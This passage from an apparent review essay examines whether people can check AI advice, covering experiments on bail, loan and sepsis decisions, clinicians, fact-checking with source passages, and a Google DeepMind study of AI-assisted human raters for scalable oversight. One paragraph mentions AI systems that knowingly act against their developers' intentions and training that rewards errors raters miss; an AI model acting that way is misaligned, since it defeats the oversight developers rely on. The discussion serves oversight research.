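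Plain steps like these can be evidence as well as argument, because a reader can redo a multiplication without trusting the model. But the reasoning averaged fewer than four steps, and participants knew they were looking for errors. In practice, reasoning can be much longer. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants found long reasoning repetitive and hard to follow, and some checked it using web searches or their own knowledge.

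Whether people notice an error in an AI's reasoning also depends on the kind of error. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one example each of an AI's reasoning about a moral situation, with a picture, and asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. People reported an error in 69% of the examples with a planted contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those that left out an important step. They also reported an error in 16% of the examples with no planted error. A confident tone made them less likely to notice errors, though it barely changed how much they said they trusted the AI.

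A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by looking at the picture, but to notice a missing step, the reader has to know what should have been there. Omissions were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined reasoning that models produced without planted mistakes.

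## Reoffending, loans and sepsis: when the outcome cannot be known in time

A lender cannot check today whether a borrower will repay a loan over the next three years, however carefully they examine the AI's advice. Judges and doctors face questions like this too, and seven of the 21 failures in Fok and Weld's table involve such cases. A logic question, by contrast, contains everything needed to settle it, so a reader who misses a gap in the AI's argument could still find it with more time.

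### Why nobody can verify a forecast

When someone makes a forecast, the outcome does not exist yet, unlike the exit of a large maze. Whether a defendant returns to court may depend on a future illness or job loss. Age and criminal record are only correlated with the outcome. The uncertainty that remains after the best possible use of the available information is called irreducible.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and 30 of them would miss court or commit a crime if released. The best forecast an AI can make from the record is a 30% risk for each defendant. Anyone who must answer yes or no makes the fewest errors by predicting good behaviour for all 100, and will still be wrong about 30 of them. An explanation based on the record cannot reduce those errors, because it would be the same for every defendant.

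New information might reduce the uncertainty in a forecast, but no document could settle the outcome in advance. In the income task described earlier, a payslip would settle the answer at once, so the uncertainty there comes only from what the participants were shown.

Waiting for the outcome is of limited use for checking AI advice. If a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. Even when the outcome is known, one missed court date does not show that a 30% risk forecast was wrong.

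### What a feature-importance display shows

The usual explanation for a forecast is a feature-importance display, which lists the details that moved the AI's answer most. For example, a display might start from an average risk of 30%, add 15 points for missed court dates and 10 for earlier arrests, and subtract 10 because the defendant is 45 years old, giving a total risk of 45%.

A reader can see from this display which factors the AI used, and might notice that it left out the defendant's new job. But the display does not show whether 45% is a good estimate, or whether this defendant will be among the 45 in 100 who break the rules. *Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Prediction of Post-TIPS Outcomes* (2026), a review of forecasts for liver patients, warns that such explanations do not prove that a factor causes the outcome or that the prediction is correct. Each factor's contribution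 also depends on the model, and the ranking of factors can change when developers recalibrate the model.

People may approve of a display simply because it agrees with them. Many heart specialists and other clinicians interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) liked these charts. One said of the top-ranked blood test, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance."

Jessica Hullman argues in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* that an ideal reasoner who already has the case details and the AI's prediction learns nothing from a feature-importance display, because software computes the display from those details and that prediction. Real people use case details imperfectly, so a display might still help them, but at best it could bring them up to the level of the ideal reasoner. Hullman therefore advises researchers to work out first how much the case details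 could improve a decision, since an explanation cannot help much if the details are nearly useless.

### Two experiments with forecasts

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) had 1,156 people judge defendants and 732 judge loan applicants. Each participant read 40 short profiles of real people and estimated the risk that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again, or that the borrower would default. They gave each estimate on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

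A forecast's score was 1 − (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 30% therefore scores 0.91 if the event does not happen and 0.51 if it does. The last row of the table is calculated from the outcomes in the sample, where 32.3% of defendants broke the terms of release and 26% of borrowers defaulted.

| | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
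| People alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People shown the AI's forecast | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who answered, saw the forecast and answered again | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| People shown the forecast, then told each outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| AI alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| A forecast of 30% for everyone | 0.781 | 0.806 |

The AI's advice helped people, but no version of it produced complementarity. One group saw the AI's forecast and which details had notably raised or lowered it, but their scores did not differ significantly from those of people who saw only the forecast.

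On both tasks, someone who forecast 30% for every profile would have done better than the people who saw the AI's forecast. Even the AI was only about 0.02 better than that constant forecast. By Hullman's test, explanations therefore had little room to help on these tasks, unless the profiles contained much information that the AI had missed.

Telling people the outcomes made their forecasts worse. After the first case, many began to forecast 0% or 100%, as if the outcome had been certain. For a person whose true risk is 30%, a forecast of 30% earns 0.79 on average, while a forecast of 0% earns 0.70. Berger and colleagues' proposal that feedback makes explanations useful therefore seems poorly suited to forecasts, as their own warning about noisy outcomes suggests.

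Green and Chen also found that people generally did not rely more on the AI in the cases where its forecast scored better. People who saw explanations relied more on the better forecasts for loans, but less on them for defendants. This is a harsh test, because a forecast's score in a single case depends heavily on luck that nobody could have predicted.

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, asked for yes-or-no answers instead. Each of the 300 participants judged 50 people, either on whether they had a high income or on whether they had reoffended within two years. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's prediction, and some also saw a rule that explained it. The rule listed a few details about the person that were enough to determine the AI's prediction, so it reliably indicated what the AI would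 predict but not whether a defendant had reoffended.

The AI predicted income correctly about 84% of the time and reoffending 69% of the time. Its predictions made people more accurate on income, and adding the rules brought no significant further improvement. On reoffending, people working alone were right 64% of the time, and neither the predictions nor the rules made a significant difference. Only 14 of the 200 people with an AI were more accurate than it was. Thirteen of them judged reoffending, and ten of those thirteen saw no explanation.

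Alufaisan and colleagues also report that people agreed with the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. This is weak evidence that they could recognise its mistakes, because a person who ignored the AI and was right 64% of the time, whether or not the AI was right, would agree with 64% of its right answers and 36% of its wrong ones.

### A judge with and without a risk score

The participants in these experiments were crowdworkers. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial in a real court in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decided whether arrested people had to pay cash bail or could sign a promise to return. In about half of the 1,891 cases, chosen at random, the judge also received risk scores and a recommendation based on age and criminal history.

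The judge can make two kinds of error: demanding cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, and not demanding it from someone who then misbehaves. Nobody can count the first kind directly, but it equals the number of people who would have behaved well without cash bail minus the number who were not asked for it and did behave well. Because the cases were divided at random, the number who would have behaved well without cash bail should be about the same in both groups. It therefore cancels out in a comparison, and the researchers could estimate the difference in error rates between the groups without knowing either group's rate.

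The recommendations did not significantly change the judge's error rate, although the judge agreed with them in about 75% of cases after seeing them, compared with 70% without seeing them. Following the recommendations automatically would have produced more errors than the judge made, at least in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes.

The judge may have learned something at the hearing that the scores left out. But the recommendations were also harsher: they were for cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge working alone required it in 25%. If most people would behave well and both kinds of error count equally, a more lenient decision-maker will make fewer errors even without being any better at predicting who will behave well.

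### Treating sepsis without a known right answer

Treatment decisions are even harder to grade. Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, partly with fluids and with vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. If a patient dies after receiving fluids, nobody can tell whether vasopressors would have saved them.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive-care clinicians think aloud as they decided how to treat four patients from hospital records. The AI sorted patients into 750 groups and recommended, for each group, the one of 25 dose combinations that seemed to give the best chance of survival. Each clinician treated one patient without the AI, one with its recommendation alone, one with the recommendation and a feature-importance chart, and one with a chart comparing several treatments.

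Clinicians rated the AI as more useful when it came with a feature-importance chart, and said the chart made them more confident than the recommendation alone, but it did not change what they chose. They fully agreed with the AI about 42% of the time with or without the chart, and 33% of the time when they had not seen its advice. The chart showed which measurements had placed the patient in a group, which is little help in judging whether the treatment would work. One clinician was surprised to see a kidney-related blood test on the chart and spent extra effort guessing at the AI's reasons.

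Twelve of the 24 clinicians accepted parts of the advice and rejected others, for example by giving the recommended fluids but holding back the vasopressor. Eleven wanted information that the AI did not have, and would have raised the patient's legs or used ultrasound to see whether fluids were likely to help. Some preferred to give fluids and reassess within an hour or two. These steps let clinicians observe some of what they would otherwise have to predict, though they do not verify the AI's recommendation.

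Fok and Weld list the study as a failure to achieve complementarity, but it could hardly have shown complementarity, because Sivaraman and colleagues had no correct answers to score against and measured only agreement.

### Can doctors tell right advice from wrong?

Recent clinical evidence is mostly discouraging. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

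The radiologists were rating an image in front of them, not making a forecast. Having the image was evidently not enough, perhaps because reading a mammogram takes skill and leaves room for doubt. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its answers become harder to check. It also cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice helped greatly and wrong advice reduced accuracy to below the unaided level.

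In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians who saw a misleading answer from a language model often failed to improve their diagnosis or made it worse, and seeing the model's reasoning afterwards did not reduce this effect. They tended to rate the misleading answers lower, so they may have sensed a problem without knowing the right diagnosis. The estimates are extremely imprecise.

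The best result comes from a sepsis study by Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They first tested an AI on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations improved on the original treatment overall but did much worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 critical care physicians six complex decisions. With simple recommendations, the physicians chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the AI. A less prescriptive kind of advice lowered this to 42.9%.

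These physicians clearly did more than defer, but complementarity also requires them to make better decisions than they would unaided. The "optimal" treatment must be an estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment.

Doctors may find it easier to recognise dangerous advice than to identify the best treatment. For *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2025), three doctors designed six simulated sepsis cases with advice meant to be either safe or unsafe. Other doctors who tried the cases agreed with those labels 93% of the time. A doctor could therefore sometimes rule out a recommendation even when no one could confirm that it was right.

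### Doing better than both without checking

People can also add something when they cannot check the AI's answer at all. A doctor at the bedside can see how ill a patient looks, and can rely less on the AI in complex cases if they know it does badly there. But what people add is not always useful. When the AI's forecast was higher than people's usual estimates, participants in Green and Chen's experiment moved about halfway towards it for Black defendants but only 12% of the way for white defendants. This difference was much smaller among people who had first made their own forecast.

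Guo and colleagues' framework, described earlier, can be used to calculate strategy-graded reliance by measuring how well people use such knowledge. Its ideal decision-maker chooses between the person's initial answer and the AI's, so only cases where the two disagree count towards reliance.

Suppose a loan officer and an AI disagree about 100 applications. In 60 ordinary cases, the AI is right 80% of the time. In the other 40, the applicant is self-employed and the officer has seen new contracts that the AI has not, so the AI is right only 30% of the time. Since a borrower either repays or defaults, the officer's initial answer is right whenever the AI's is wrong.

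The real officer follows the AI in 70 cases, 45 ordinary and 25 self-employed, choosing at random within each group. The table shows how many of the 100 decisions would be right on average.

| Way of deciding | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Always use the officer's initial answer | 40 |
| Always follow the AI | 60 |
| Ideal: follow the AI in the 60 ordinary cases only | 76 |
| Ideal, but made to follow the AI 70 times | 72 |
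| The real officer | 57 |

The ideal decision-maker beats both the officer and the AI without verifying a single forecast. The possible gain from combining them is 76 − 60, or 16 decisions. Guo and colleagues use this gain as the unit for two kinds of loss:

**reliance loss = (76 − 72) / 16 = 0.25**

**discrimination loss = (72 − 57) / 16 = 0.94**

The reliance loss comes from the officer following the AI 70 times instead of 60, and the much larger discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. The two losses add up to more than 1 because the officer did worse than the AI alone.

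The officer relies on the AI too much, but telling them to trust it less could make their decisions worse. If they overrode it in ten more cases, chosen at random from the 70, they would reach the ideal level of reliance, but their expected score would fall from 57 to about 54.6. Teaching the officer that new contracts matter would be far more useful.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In the experiment on fake hotel reviews, even the ideal decision-maker barely beat the AI, so there was little chance of finding complementarity. On the law school logic questions used by Bansal and colleagues, nearly all of the loss came from poor discrimination. In the third experiment, which asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again, those who answered before seeing the AI's advice had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination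 loss.

Irreducible uncertainty makes an ideal decision-maker's performance hard to estimate from data. If every case in an experiment is different, a computer can pick whichever answer turned out to be right each time, which credits the ideal decision-maker with predicting chance outcomes. Guo and colleagues used this optimistic estimate for their main results and confirmed their conclusions with a more conservative one that groups similar cases. In forecasting tasks, the optimistic estimate can count unavoidable errors as a failure to tell cases apart.

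## Fact-checking: source passages compared with AI explanations

Many factual questions have answers that people can already look up, unlike the question of whether a borrower will repay a loan. An AI can show the relevant passage beside its answer, so the theory of verifiability should apply well to fact-checking.

In the Einstein example, the AI says he was born in Ulm and quotes a sentence from a biography as support. Fok and Weld argue that such a sentence can settle the question without the surrounding text if it comes from a trusted source. If the AI had answered Munich and quoted a sentence about the family moving there in 1880, the reader could see that the sentence didn't say where he was born. But if the biography named the wrong town and the AI repeated it, even a careful reader would confirm the wrong answer.

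### Two early successes

Two of the five successes in Fok and Weld's table are question-answering experiments of this sort. In one, *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), more than 500 crowdworkers accepted or rejected an AI's answers to questions that people had typed into Google. The researchers picked questions so that half of the answers were right. Participants earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one and got nothing for rejecting an answer. Some heard the AI's output and others read it. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

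| Given with the answer | Heard | Read |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | – |
| The AI's confidence | 68% | – |
| Confidence and one sentence from Wikipedia | 76% | 75% |
| Confidence and a longer Wikipedia passage | 70% | 78% |

The passages helped more than the AI's confidence did, unlike the highlights on beer reviews. González and colleagues suggest this is because a passage adds information, while highlights only point to words the reader already has. The effort of checking seems to matter here too. The longer passage helped most on the screen, but when read aloud, it helped no more than confidence alone, perhaps because a listener can't skim or go back.

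Even when they saw the longer passage, people accepted about 30% of the wrong answers. The passages were also better than those an ordinary user would get, because the researchers had removed questions where the AI was right but its passage did not justify the answer.

Whether this was complementarity depends on the value of rejecting an answer. The figures imply that people who read the longer passage accepted about 85% of the right answers. Out of 100 questions, they would end up with about 43 right answers, 15 wrong ones and 42 questions with no answer, while accepting everything would give 50 right and 50 wrong. People therefore did worse than the AI if only the number of right answers counts, but better if a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good, as it did under the bonus scheme.

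The other experiment, in *What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018), used Quizbowl, a trivia game in which players hear or read a question word by word and try to answer before it ends. The clues get easier as the question goes on. An AI teammate offered guesses, and players saw different combinations of its scores, passages it had matched to the question, and highlights on the important words.

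Passages helped novices most, but novices also trusted the AI too readily and answered too early for their skill level. Experts were better at ignoring bad suggestions. Highlighting in the question was the most useful single aid for experts, and it is closer to a rationale than to evidence. Feng and Boyd-Graber note that highlights require less attention, since players have to look away from the question to read a passage.

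One question described an essay whose author had refused to pay a poll tax. Three experts who saw a passage about Thoreau's refusal gave the right answer, *Civil Disobedience*, before the question was half over. No expert without the passage answered correctly until 72% of the way through. On another question, the AI correctly guessed Copernicus and showed a passage noting that the preface to his book was "not actually by him". The passage supported the guess, but three experts rejected it, possibly because of the word "not".

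### Search results, explanations or both

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared source passages directly with an AI's explanations. They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, half of them false. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Other people had written the claims to be hard to judge, and checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia.

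Each of five groups had 16 people. One group saw only the claims, and another saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search system ranked as most relevant. A third saw a verdict and a short explanation from ChatGPT, which had been given the same ten paragraphs. A fourth saw ChatGPT argue both that the claim was true and that it was false. The last group saw the paragraphs together with the verdict and the explanation, which included citations to the paragraphs. ChatGPT's verdicts were right for 78% of the claims.

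The table gives the percentage of correct judgements. The overall figures for the last two groups are estimates from the other columns.

| Shown with the claim | All claims | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | about 69% | 73% | 56% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% |

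People who read the AI explanations were as accurate as people who read the source passages, and took 1 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But when the AI's verdict was wrong, the explanation readers did worse than people who had no help. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they do not seem to have noticed that the wrong ones needed a closer look. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted it.

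Showing people arguments for both sides prevented much of this overreliance, but they then judged fewer claims correctly when the single verdict would have been right. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. He was third in one argument and fifth in the other, with 2,326 wins in both. A reader with only the arguments could not tell which rank was right, though a league table would have shown it. About 42% of the reasons this group gave for their judgements were about which side sounded stronger.

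The last group's result is the hardest to reconcile with the theory. They had the AI's verdict, the reasons for it and the source text, and they spent 2.7 minutes on each claim. Yet they accepted 57% of the wrong verdicts, and their overall accuracy was about the same as the AI's. No group achieved complementarity.

Missing evidence accounts for only part of this. For 81.5% of the claims, the ten paragraphs contained every sentence needed to settle the claim. ChatGPT's verdicts were right on 80.4% of those claims and 67.6% of the rest, so about 32 of its 44 errors on the 200 claims came with all the evidence needed to expose them. But people had to find that evidence, which was two or more sentences, in nearly 1,900 words. In the Einstein example, the AI picks out the one sentence that matters, whereas people in this experiment had to do much of the search themselves, even with citations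 and highlighted key words.

When people who saw both the passages and ChatGPT's explanation caught a wrong verdict, Si and colleagues traced 63.5% of these correct judgements to the passages and 15.9% to contradictions in the explanation. Among people who saw only the explanation, contradictions accounted for 40.7%. In one such contradiction, ChatGPT rejected a true claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation put his death in Osterville, Massachusetts, and his grave in the Bronx, New York.

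With 16 people in each group, some of these differences could be due to chance, including the gap between 54% and 43% on the AI's errors. The study used GPT-3.5, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes on such claims.

### Opening a source or only seeing it

Chatbots usually offer links instead of ten paragraphs of text. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues described earlier, adding links made participants less likely to agree with wrong answers, although they opened a link in only 22% to 28% of cases. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened any, while 45 opened at least one for every question that had links.

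The links could have helped either because people checked them or because of how they looked. The table separates these cases, combining answers with and without an explanation.

| | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No links shown | 73% | 20% |
| Links shown, none opened | 75% | 24% |
| Links shown, at least one opened | 82% | 37% |

When the AI was wrong, showing links raised accuracy from about 20% to 27%. A little over half of that gain came from the quarter of cases in which someone opened a link. The rest came from cases in which nobody did, and is small enough to be due to chance. This split is only suggestive because people chose whether to open a link, and those who did may have been more careful or may already have doubted the answer.

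People who left the links unopened accepted slightly fewer wrong answers, which suggests that links did not work only by making answers look credible. But the presence of links did affect how sure people felt. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, even though 68% of those final answers were wrong. Participants described being influenced by both the content and the presence of sources. Forty-five wrote that they had gone against the AI because a source conflicted with it, and 29 because there were no sources.

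People who opened a source when the AI was wrong still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time. Some links took a lot of work to use. For the question of whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, one set of links led to population statistics, so the reader had to find two figures and compare them.

Adding an explanation also seemed to weaken the effect of links. When the AI was wrong, people were right 32% of the time with links alone and 23% with links and an explanation. They may have felt less need to check the links when there was an explanation. They opened them slightly less often, though that difference could be due to chance.

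Contradictions helped about as much as links. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. This result comes from only three questions, and it depends on the AI making a mistake that readers can see.

The AI was right exactly half the time, and people given only links did slightly better, averaging 52.6%. This technically looks like complementarity, since most people in a pilot study had got these questions wrong without help, but the lead is within the range of chance, and tossing a coin would also average 50%.

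A more accurate AI would change which design is best. If people responded in the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy by the earlier formula would be 69% with links alone, 72% with an explanation alone and 74% with both, all far below the AI's own 90%. Links alone beat an explanation alone only when the AI is right less than about 75% of the time. These estimates are probably too low for ordinary questions, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that mislead people, but they show how a design that reduces overreliance can still lower overall accuracy.

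### Evidence on the same screen

People may leave links unopened because following them takes effort. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence one click away, in the same window as the AI's verdict. Their 208 participants assessed eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. For each claim, they saw whether the AI judged it true or false and how certain the AI was, and could open two short documents the AI had used.

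One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the AI was or wasn't certain. The third group saw no explanation, only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty. Participants had five minutes per claim. They had to imagine they were publishing assessments, and chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Among people without a real explanation, 83% opened everything, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups. Participants reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions, the explanation in 52% and their own knowledge in 20%.

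Convenience may not be the only reason for the difference from Kim and colleagues' experiment, because the setting differed in other ways too. The explanations referred to the documents by number, and a fact-checking role may have encouraged people to check. Being watched can also encourage checking. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT and opened sources 64% of the time.

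Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference to either figure. Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations don't necessarily cause overreliance when people can see the evidence. They may be right, but every participant had access to the documents, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened without that access.

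Sun (2026) adds a comparison from the same experiment in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. People used the AI's verdict 50% of the time when they reported relying on evidence and 64% of the time when they did not. Reading the documents may have made people more sceptical, or they may have read them because they were already sceptical. The rates also combine right and wrong verdicts, so they do not show whether people who used the evidence were better at telling the two apart.

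In this experiment, the AI's confidence score did not predict its accuracy, because the researchers had balanced the verdicts so that confident ones were right exactly as often as hesitant ones. People had access to the evidence but were still swayed by the score, using 63% of the confident verdicts and only 47% of the hesitant ones.

Warren and colleagues did not measure complementarity directly. Participants who chose to do more research had not yet given an answer, and they might have thought the AI was wrong or just been unsure. No group judged the claims without the AI. There were also few claims, and some of the AI's four mistakes may have been easy to suspect. For example, it accepted the claim that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics, which the word "all" is enough to make doubtful.

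The researchers originally asked people whether each claim was true or false. They changed the question after early participants focused on the documents and largely ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. Those participants' approach was reasonable, because if two short documents can settle a claim, the AI helps by finding them and its verdict adds little.

### When a real passage misleads

A passage can be genuine and still fail to support the answer. González and colleagues looked at the questions that most often misled people and found that 60% to 65% of the errors involved passages that were plausible but did not answer the question. For example, when asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the AI answered Saint Anthony of Padua and quoted a sentence about his birth name, nationality and religious order. The sentence did not mention adoption, but it was about a saint, and many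 people accepted it.

Another 30% to 35% of errors involved passages that shared words with the question. When asked how many teams play in baseball's National League, the AI answered 30 and showed a sentence giving 30 as the total for the National and American Leagues, "with 15 teams in each league". Many people accepted the wrong answer even though the passage contained the right one. Both errors were easy to catch by reading closely, so people may not check an answer well even when a passage lets them.

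Reading a quotation closely doesn't help when it leaves out important context. One claim in Warren and colleagues' experiment was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The claim came from an internet meme that quoted part of a longer text. According to the full text, this may be true of a badly placed windmill, but one on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. A reader who saw only the shortened quotation would find that it matched the claim. The documents in the experiment included the missing context, but an AI that selected its evidence badly, or to push a particular view, could leave it out. Warren and colleagues warn that such cherry-picking could be very persuasive, especially when the full documents are too long to read.

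Incomplete evidence is a particular problem when a claim is false, because not finding something in a limited set of documents does not prove that it isn't there. Si and colleagues' participants had to judge whether the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. ChatGPT listed nine tours from the passages and concluded that they did not support the claim. This was the right verdict, but the passages could have left out two other tours. One participant found only a couple of tours in the passages and still judged the claim true.

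Readers also need some way to judge the source. Warren and colleagues withheld source names to keep people's opinions of particular publishers from affecting the results, and told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Many still found it hard to trust documents of unknown origin. Some tried to infer a document's origin from its format, its language and, most often, whether it contained statistics. One participant said they sided with the AI when the evidence had numbers "from respectable sources", although no sources were identified.

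Kim and colleagues used only real, relevant links in their experiment, and the linked pages were mostly accurate. They point out that AI search tools often make statements that their cited sources do not support, and that chatbots sometimes invent sources. A reader who opens an invented source will probably discover the problem, but about three quarters of readers do not open the links, and a false citation may reassure them as much as a real one.

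## Google DeepMind's factuality study: which parts of the AI's output help human raters

In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who had the source passages, the AI's explanation and its verdict still accepted more than half of the wrong verdicts. They might have done better without seeing the verdict. Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea in *Human-AI Complementarity* (October 2025, later revised) by showing different people different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. They also tested whether people should judge every case or only those where the AI was unsure.

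The participants worked as raters, whom AI developers pay to judge a model's answers. Developers use these judgements to train and test models, so training can reward mistakes that raters miss. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans for dealing with AI systems that knowingly act against their developers' intentions. The plans begin with good oversight and rely partly on AI to provide it. Google DeepMind's researchers call this amplified oversight, another name for the scalable oversight that Bowman and colleagues studied.

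In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the results were ready, Bridgers (2024) explained that the team started with factual accuracy because chatbots already make factual errors, people already find them hard to catch, and whether a reply is accurate is less a matter of opinion than whether it is good.

### The sentences, the raters and the AI

The test set contained 1,918 sentences from replies that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In a typical example, a reply about why some lakes are green mentions phosphorus and nitrogen, and the rater judges the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the right answer.

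The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained for fact-checking. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, extracted exact quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of outputs that agreed with it became the AI's confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 outputs called a sentence accurate, the answer was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. The AI used only two verdicts, so its confidence could not fall below 0.5. The confidence was a fairly good guide to how often the AI was right.

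The raters were crowdworkers with no special skill in fact-checking, but they could search the web. In the first wave of the study, 475 of them judged the sentences without any help from the AI. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and the AI 87.7%. Each sentence had five or six ratings on average, and the majority of them was right 80.6% of the time. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority, which is still below the AI.)

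### Sending people only the uncertain sentences

Jain and colleagues then combined the two sets of answers, using the AI's answer when its confidence was above 0.62 and the raters' majority answer otherwise.

The rule sent 280 of the 1,918 sentences to human raters. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority 71.3%, a difference of about 30 sentences, which raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. On the other 1,638 sentences, these figures imply that the AI was right about 92% of the time and the raters about 82%, so sending those to the raters too would have lowered accuracy.

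Hybridization produced this complementarity. The raters never saw the AI's answers, so the gain cannot have come from checking its advice. But it did depend on the raters being able to look things up, so the same rule might bring no gain on loan forecasts.

The researchers picked 0.62 because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences, so the result probably overstates how well the rule works. They did not test it on new sentences. A range of other cut-offs below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the improvement does not depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

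### Nine kinds of assistance

For the second wave, the researchers divided the raters into ten groups. One group again worked without the AI, and each of the others saw a different version of its output. The results below concern the 280 uncertain sentences, which are a hard test because the AI was less accurate on them than the raters it was advising.

One group saw only the AI's search queries and the snippets they returned. Another also saw the evidence, a numbered list of quotations the AI had selected, each usually a couple of sentences long with a link to its source. Six groups saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence, and the reasoning always came with the evidence. The last group saw a debate. Every version carried warnings that the AI could be misleading.

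The table shows individual raters' accuracy for the versions with reported overall scores. The 45% figure is calculated from the other two in its row.

| Shown to raters | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
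| Debate | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

(A chart caption gives the score without help as 69.3%, but 67.3% fits the breakdown. The 71.3% in the first row matches the majority vote from the first wave only by coincidence.)

Search results with evidence were the only assistance that made raters significantly more accurate overall. When the AI was right, evidence raised their accuracy by eight points. When the AI was wrong, raters did slightly better with evidence than without help, though that difference could easily be due to chance. In the earlier formula, evidence raised q1 without lowering q0, as the argument for checkable explanations predicts.

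Adding reasoning and verdicts raised q1 by about 15 points and lowered q0 by about 16. The AI was right on only three fifths of these sentences, so the two effects largely cancelled out. These raters had the same kind of evidence as the group that did best, but they evidently used it less when they also had the AI's reasoning and verdict. The layout may have contributed, since the sample output puts the reasoning and verdict before the quotations.

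### What the quotations added

The sample output shows how a reader can learn more from the evidence than from the reasoning based on it. The AI judges it accurate that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, reasoning that adults need 40 mg a day and 100 g of strawberries contains 58.8 mg. Both numbers match its quotations, but the reasoning omits another quotation that puts the usual range at 5 to 50 mg per 100 g. The verdict may well be right anyway, but only someone who read the quotations would learn how much the amount varies.

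This could also explain why evidence did no harm when the AI was wrong. An AI can find the right passage and misread it, and a person who sees only the passage may read it correctly. Jain and colleagues suggest this explanation. But they classified each case by whether the AI's final verdict was right and did not grade the quotations separately, so nobody knows how often a wrong verdict came with good evidence.

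The search results already contained the snippets from which the AI chose its quotations, but they hardly helped on their own. They are a little like the written directions in the maze studies, because the answer may be there but takes work to extract. However, the difference between 73.3% with evidence and 68.7% with search results alone was not statistically significant, so the comparison between the two is weaker than it looks.

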